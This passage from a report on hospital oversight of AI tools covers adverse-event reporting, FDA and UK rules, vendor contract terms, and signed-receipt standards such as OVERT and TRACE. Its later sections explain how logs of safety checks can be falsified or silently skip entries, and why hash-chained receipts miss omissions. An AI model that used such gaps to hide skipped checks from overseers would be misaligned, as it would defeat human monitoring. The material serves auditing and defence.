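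A flag also works only if the person filing the report knows that AI was involved. A hospital with interaction records could automatically list on each report every AI tool, with its version, that handled the patient's data in the previous month. The safety office could then find all reports that list a particular version of a tool. Being listed would not show that a tool caused the event, since a scribe used at nearly every visit would appear on nearly every report.

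*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance from the Joint Commission (the main US hospital accreditor) and CHAI (an industry coalition), recommends that hospitals treat AI-related harm and near misses like other patient safety events. It also asks them to voluntarily share de-identified details with an independent body, such as a Patient Safety Organization, which collects confidential reports from many hospitals. A body that received thirty reports of invented prescriptions could recognise a fault in the product, which a single hospital might miss if it saw one case and dismissed it.

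The Joint Commission and CHAI favour voluntary reporting because they fear that new rules would slow innovation. Confidentiality should encourage hospitals to report candidly, but voluntary systems tend to get few reports, and a hospital that never looks for AI errors will have none to report. The Joint Commission has since launched a certification, also voluntary, that covers a hospital's governance and monitoring but not individual AI products (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*).

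### What must go to a regulator

In the United States, the duty to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends on whether the AI tool is legally a medical device. Software that analyzes scans usually qualifies. Joyce and colleagues note that many documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, so the invented lithium prescription would probably not have to be reported to the FDA, even if it harmed the patient. Some states require hospitals to report certain deaths and serious injuries, whether or not AI was involved.

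For medical devices, the federal rules are as follows:

| Who | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public |
| Hospital | Deaths, to the FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries, to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
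| Individual clinician or patient | Nothing, though they may report voluntarily | None |

An event can be reportable even if the cause was a user's mistake or a poor label. Suppose software for reading head scans, a regulated device, misses a bleed and the patient dies. The hospital has to report the death if the software may have contributed, even before the cause is proven. If a radiologist catches the missed bleed in time, the hospital has no federal duty to report, but it should still tell the manufacturer, which may have to report it.

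In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to report adverse incidents themselves rather than rely on the vendor. They should report both in the hospital's own system and to the medicines and devices regulator through its Yellow Card scheme. The definition of an adverse incident includes events that almost caused an injury or that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment, so the missed bleed would count.

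### What the national databases show

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mainly found that MAUDE reveals little about AI. The paper linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). This does not show that the two products are dangerous, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting, and MAUDE does not record how often people use each device.

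The reports often lacked important details. None included the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. The reports' categories could also be misleading. Neither of the two reports classified as deaths, both about users of the glucose monitor, contained any sign that the device was to blame.

Babic and colleagues also point out that better forms would not solve the problem of poor calibration, because no single case would prompt a report. Software that gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease has not necessarily malfunctioned if the patient turns out not to have it. But if it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated.

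Later figures are larger but no easier to interpret. A Reuters investigation, carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. Of these, at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The TruDi system for guiding sinus surgery had 8 reports in about three years before its maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. At least 10 of the later reports described injuries, including two strokes. The current owner replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but nobody can calculate whether the risk rose without knowing how many operations used the system before and after the change.

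Outside the United States, even counting adverse event reports for AI devices is difficult. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20 regulators' databases and found that most do not mark which devices use AI. Some regulators do not publish their adverse event reports.

A lack of reports is not good evidence that a device is safe. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices and searched both MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them, compared with 31 of the other 872. But 826 devices had no report or notice in either source, and 22 of the 43 recalled devices were among them. The search matched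 devices by name and may have missed some reports, but a hospital relying on these databases would have had no warning before about half of the recalls.

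## Obtaining evidence from vendors under contract and law

Public databases often contain no warning before a recall, so a hospital has to rely mainly on records of its own use. For products it buys, the vendor often holds those records. The hospital has the most bargaining power to secure access before it signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

### What to ask for before signing

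The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from a coalition of American healthcare providers, insurers and technology companies, says standard software contracts are insufficient for AI and lists terms to add. It suggests 30 days' notice of ordinary updates and 72 hours' notice of security patches, along with release notes, a test environment, the right to delay or reject an update, and a way to restore the previous version. It also suggests that vendors report security incidents within 24 to 48 hours and help investigate them. One of the guide's two leaders works for Censinet, which sells risk-management software and could profit if hospitals assess vendors more thoroughly, but the terms are sensible regardless.

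The guide's main list of AI terms doesn't include an export of individual interaction records or the result of each safety control, so a hospital has to add both. The invented hospital might ask its scribe vendor for six things and test each answer during a trial:

| Request | Term in the contract | Test before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Record-level export | Every interaction record, each day, with the hospital's own visit number | Stage ten visits with actors, abandon one halfway, and look for all ten in the next day's export |
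| Control results | The result of every control the vendor runs on each note, with errors and time-outs kept separate from passes | Have the vendor disable a control in the test environment, then check that the export shows an error |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice of changes to the model, prompt or filters, including changes by the vendor's own suppliers | Ask for last year's list of changes and compare it with the version numbers another customer saw |
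| Retention | Transcripts and drafts for 180 days; versions and control results for as long as the note | Ask for the full record of a demonstration visit from five months ago |
| Test cases | Permission to send planted cases through the live system at any time | Send some during the trial without telling the vendor which they are |
| Help in incidents | A named contact, an immediate stop to deletion, and the full record within 48 hours | Hold a drill on a Saturday and time the response |

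With 30 days' notice of the update and a test environment, the hospital could have run a planted case through version 4.3 of the scribe before the Riverside clinic used it. The dose check would have returned no result, and the hospital could have rejected the update before it affected 800 notes.

A vendor may be unable to keep a promise to notify the hospital of changes to its product's AI model if the company that supplies the model doesn't notify the vendor. The hospital should therefore ask which model the product uses and whether the vendor can keep the product on a specific version of it.

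The guide lists confidentiality of test results as a contract term, and a broad version could stop a hospital from warning others about a fault. But the guide also advises hospitals to accept no limits on reporting safety events to regulators. A hospital could ask the vendor to extend that exception to other customers and patient safety organisations.

### Turning a promise into a claim that someone can check

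A salesperson may promise that an AI scribe "checks every note". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes that buyers have vendors restate such promises with four elements: the rule and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to check the promise and who writes them, and how to decide whether the promise was kept.

Suppose the scribe's vendor runs a check that searches the transcript for each drug named in the draft note. The restated promise might be that in March, version 2 of this check returned a pass, flag or block for every note the scribe drafted for the hospital, before the doctor could open the draft. The vendor supplies the results, and the hospital supplies the list of notes from its own patient-record system.

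If a vendor claims that it ran a check on every note in a month, a single note without a result contradicts the claim, as long as none of that month's results were lost. If a storage failure erased a day's results, the hospital can't tell whether the claim holds for that day's notes, because the check may have run. To support the claim, the hospital needs a complete list of the month's notes and a result for each one. Agreeing on these rules in advance prevents a later argument about whether a missing result counts as a failure.

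Zhao illustrates the method with an invented law-firm-style case about emails and has not tested it on real claims. The method is still useful in procurement, because a vendor that can't name the records that would support a promise probably can't produce them after an incident.

### What a small hospital can do

A hospital with twenty doctors is unlikely to get a large vendor to rewrite its contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that small and rural hospitals start with a short set of essential questions. Three useful questions are whether the hospital can export individual records, how long the vendor keeps them, and how the vendor announces changes. Written answers are useful even if the contract stays the same. The hospital can also buy through a regional network or purchasing group, or ask larger customers which terms they got and request the same ones.

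Some monitoring needs little help from the vendor. Staff can act out the same five visits every month and compare the draft notes with earlier ones, which might reveal an unannounced update. If each visit lasts ten minutes, the recordings take less than an hour. If the vendor deletes transcripts after 14 days, a clerk can copy ten random notes and their transcripts each week, for a sample of 520 a year. These copies need the same protection as the rest of the patient record, and the hospital should first check that its contract and its notices to patients allow them.

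The retention period may be a setting, as it is for the Heidi and Athelas scribes, so the hospital may be able to extend it without negotiating with the vendor.

If the vendor won't provide control results, a small hospital can also turn off the riskiest features, such as drafting prescriptions, and use the scribe only for the history and examination. A one-year contract is better than a five-year one because the threat to leave may be the hospital's only bargaining power.

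### Logs that vendors write about themselves

A vendor that agrees to every term may still supply an inaccurate log. In DiMe's profile, Jennifer Shannon's company GLACIS objects that vendors' logs are self-attested: the vendor reports on its own controls, and nobody else can confirm the report. If a patient complains about a note and the vendor's log shows that the transcript check passed it, the hospital can't tell whether the check returned a pass or someone changed a time-out to a pass after the complaint. An honest vendor's log can also be wrong if a bug makes the software write "pass" by default.

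*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes four levels of log protection. If a log has no protection, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. In an append-only log, people can add entries but cannot delete or reorder them. A hash-chained log links the entries, so changing one breaks the links after it. A signed log also lets outsiders verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them. Only two of the approaches the paper surveys had tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

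GLACIS proposes to remedy this with evidence that an outsider can verify. According to the DiMe profile, one health system told vendors that it would consider them only if they installed software to produce such evidence. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the health system is unnamed and the story comes from a company that sells this kind of software, but it does suggest that a large buyer can make independent evidence a condition of sale.

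### How a signed receipt works

Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, describes a simple format for a signed receipt. Chueayen works at Aqta Technologies, and the document is a draft that no standards body has adopted. A slightly fuller receipt for the transcript check on last Tuesday's amlodipine note would involve five steps:

1. Hash the content. The vendor's software computes a hash of the transcript and another of the draft, each 64 characters long. The receipt contains only the hashes, so a reader cannot see what anyone said.
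2. Write the entry. The software adds the time, the scribe's version, the name of the check and its result. It arranges them in a fixed format, because even an extra space would make the signature fail.
3. Sign the entry. The software uses a private key, a secret number that only the vendor holds, to compute a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot create one.
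4. Chain it to the previous entry. Each receipt includes the hash of the one before. If someone alters or deletes receipt 57, receipt 58 no longer matches.
5. Verify it. A hospital, a court or a patient's expert recomputes the hashes and tests the signature without contacting the vendor. They have to get the public key separately, for example from the contract, because a forger could attach their own key to a false receipt.

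If the vendor holds the only copy of the receipts, chaining doesn't stop it from altering them. The vendor has the private key, so it can change receipt 57, then rebuild and sign every later receipt, and the chain will still be valid. The hospital can detect this if the vendor sends it the hash of the newest receipt every evening. If the vendor later rewrites Tuesday's receipts, the chain will no longer match the hash the hospital stored on Tuesday night.

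Hashes do not always protect privacy either. Nobody could guess a whole transcript, but if the software hashed only a date of birth, an attacker could find it by trying all 40,000 or so possible dates, in well under a second. Chueayen advises treating these hashes as potentially personal data.

### What a valid receipt proves

A valid receipt proves that someone with the vendor's key signed the entry and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entry was true when it was signed. If a bug writes "pass" by default, the software will sign that too. The vendor also chooses the time on the receipt, so proving when a receipt existed requires other evidence, such as a log that a third party observed, as Chueayen points out.

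A valid receipt also does not show that the control was effective or the output correct. The transcript check would have passed the amlodipine draft because the drug's name was in the transcript, and the vendor could have issued a valid receipt for it.

The largest gap in signed receipts is that they don't reveal missing entries. Suppose the dose check had issued a signed receipt for every result in the month of the Riverside failure. All 19,200 receipts would have been valid, and none would have shown that the other 800 notes had skipped the check. Chaining the receipts would not have helped, because it can reveal a deleted receipt but not one the software never created. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

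Zhao proves that better signatures cannot fix this. Suppose a vendor's log contains 1,000 notes, each with a completed check. The scribe may have written only those notes, or it may have written one more and skipped both the check and the log entry. The log is the same in both cases, so nobody who reads only that log can confirm that the vendor checked every note.

In a small experiment that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's own software kept. Hash-chaining that log revealed none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software revealed all 28. The invented hospital already has such an outside source in the list of notes it uses to calculate control coverage, and that list would have revealed the 800 missing receipts.

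A receipt can also exist but not reach the person who asks for it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) suggests sending each receipt to several independent logs so that no single operator can hide it.

### OVERT

*Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust* (OVERT, 2026) is an open specification for receipts showing that safety controls ran. GLACIS wrote the initial draft. The first version appeared on 25 March 2026 and version 1.1 on 11 June. Patient data stays with the organisation that runs the AI, which shares only hashes and signed receipts.

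GLACIS's *OVERT 1.1* (2026) includes a sample receipt for a note drafted by an AI scribe. The receipt contains hashes of the input and output, the model's name, signatures from the operator and a witness, and the receipt's position in the chain. It also records that the software evaluated 14 rules, none of which was triggered, and that a check for patient data leaks passed.

The sample receipt gives the number of rules but names only the leak check. If an update replaced the rule on drug doses with one on spelling, the receipt would still show 14 rules. A hospital should therefore ask for a named result for each control it depends on. Version 1.1 also specifies conditions in which the software writes no receipt instead of a partial one. This avoids misleading receipts, but only someone who checks for missing receipts would notice the failure.

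OVERT has four levels of assurance, which GLACIS's *The OVERT conformance ladder for AI conformity assessment* explains:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | The organisation declares which controls it has |
| 2 | The controls actively run on each request |
| 3 | Signed and chained receipts, with a notary that the operator controls |
| 4 | Signed and chained receipts, with a notary and an assessor independent of the operator |

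GLACIS places its own product at level 3. The DiMe profile describes the product's records as independently attested, but GLACIS's own scale reserves independent attestation for level 4. How much this matters depends on who operates the notary. The hospital still has to trust the vendor if the vendor controls it. A notary controlled by the hospital makes the receipts independent of the vendor, but a patient who sues the hospital might not consider them independent.

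GLACIS has a commercial interest in OVERT because it sells software that produces the receipts. GLACIS's *Intellectual Property Rights Policy* (2026) lists three US provisional patent applications on related methods. GLACIS irrevocably promises not to assert patents against anyone whose product conforms to the standard, so competitors can implement it without paying. GLACIS still benefits if hospitals require OVERT, because its product is already built around the standard.

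### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) relies on computer chips. The company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced TRACE on 25 August.

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the cloud company's administrators cannot read. The processor computes a hash of the software in that area and signs the hash with a key tied to the chip. An outsider can compare this hash with that of the approved software, and the two would not match if the vendor had run a different program there.

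The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) combines this hardware evidence with hashes of the model, the policy in force and the agent's tool calls. The record could help show that an approved agent ran with the hospital's policy switched on. But it has no separate field for the result of each safety control, so on its own it would not show whether the dose check finished for a particular note.

GLACIS's *AI attestation, explained* describes hardware evidence as complementary to OVERT, because hardware evidence shows which code is running but not what the system decided on a given request. That is fair for hardware evidence alone, but TRACE narrows the gap by adding the policy and tool calls.

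The developers of TRACE have commercial interests too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) describes OPAQUE as a vendor of confidential computing, which TRACE depends on. AMD and Intel sell the processors, and Microsoft sells cloud services that use them. The Linux Foundation's role should make it harder for one company to control the specification, but it does not make the specification effective. Version 0.1 was a developer preview, and later changes could break existing software. Developers downloaded TRACE's software nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, but this number includes repeat downloads and isn't evidence that any hospital uses the software.

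Neither GLACIS's account of OVERT nor the Linux Foundation's announcement of TRACE cites an independent evaluation. A hospital has little reason to reject an otherwise good product for lacking OVERT or TRACE. A daily export to the hospital's own storage gives much of the same protection, because the vendor cannot later change the hospital's copy. Signed receipts add most when the hospital has to convince a third party, such as a court, that neither it nor the vendor altered the record.

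### What laws and professional bodies require

As of December 2026, none of the main rules and guidelines below gives a hospital a general right to a vendor's record of each interaction:

| Source | Records of interactions or summary monitoring | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of events, without a list of what a clinical record must contain | Law, starting in December 2027 or August 2028 |
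| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Summary monitoring by the vendor | Law, but only for high-risk systems |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Summary monitoring by the manufacturer | Draft recommendations from January 2025 |
| Joint Commission and CHAI | Summary monitoring by the hospital | Voluntary |
| Royal College of Radiologists | Mostly audits and trends | Professional guidance |

#### The EU AI Act

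The AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices and software that triages emergency patients. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may belong to neither group.

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". The logs have to help people identify risks, monitor the product after sale and follow how it operates. This comes closest to requiring records of individual interactions, and it would be hard to meet these aims without recording at least some interactions. But the article does not specify which events a clinical system must log, whereas for remote biometric identification it requires the start and end time of each use. Zhao argues that compliance with Article 12 does not ensure that the records can settle a particular claim.

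Articles 19 and 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, require vendors and hospitals to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. They do not require a vendor to give its logs to the hospital, so a European hospital still needs a contract term on export. It also needs a longer retention period if it wants to investigate errors discovered after a year.

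Article 72 requires vendors to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. A vendor could do much of this with summary figures, such as error rates and trends in complaints.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's summary, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include emergency triage software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety laws. The later date applies to medical devices, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' (2026) summary of the provisional deal. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 72 is in another chapter, but it has little practical effect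 until those dates because the delayed sections include the definition of "high-risk".

The Norwegian Directorate of Health recommends testing new versions of an AI system on a fixed data set, recording where predictions differ from actual outcomes, and reporting errors in use. Recording those differences requires linking each prediction to a patient, so a hospital that follows this advice will need some individual records even if it reports only totals.

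#### The United States

The FDA's expectations concern medical devices, so they do not cover most AI scribes. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that manufacturers who rely on monitoring to control a device's risks describe their monitoring plan when they apply for authorisation. In September 2025, it asked the public how best to measure AI devices' performance in real-world use, including which metrics and data sources to use and what should trigger a response. It did not propose new duties in that request. In both documents, the FDA focused on changes in performance over time and did not ask for a record of every interaction.

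The FDA can also approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make specified updates without a new application. The device can therefore change after a hospital buys it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that contracts require vendors to comply with these plans. The hospital should also ask for a copy of the plan and for notice each time the vendor uses it.

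The guidance that the Joint Commission and CHAI published in September 2025 recommends that hospitals keep monitoring AI tools, with more attention to those that carry more risk. It also recommends checking performance and outcomes and having a way to report problems to the vendor. These are summary measures, and the guidance does not specify a record for each interaction. CHAI has since released playbooks on AI governance, and the Joint Commission has introduced a voluntary certification. A hospital could probably earn that certification and still be unable to show whether a dose check ran for a particular note.

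#### The United Kingdom

The Royal College of Radiologists recommends regular audits of AI outputs against pathology results or patients' outcomes where possible, and otherwise against radiologists' reports or follow-up scans. These audits examine individual cases, but the college does not ask departments to record every case. Its guidance covers AI for medical imaging and excludes large language models, so it does not apply to AI scribes.

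The college also lists questions for vendors, including which metrics customers receive, whether the vendor retests performance after updates, and whether it supplies version numbers and error logs when a customer reports an incident. The only question about logs of AI use is an additional one for companies whose platforms run other vendors' AI tools. The college advises departments to establish whether the platform company or the AI vendor is responsible for collecting monitoring data, since each may assume the other is doing so.

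Since October 2024, UK law has required providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The inventory must include the current version and the year it was installed. If a vendor updates the software in June, the year alone cannot show which version analysed a scan from March, so a department should also record the exact date and keep the entries for earlier versions.
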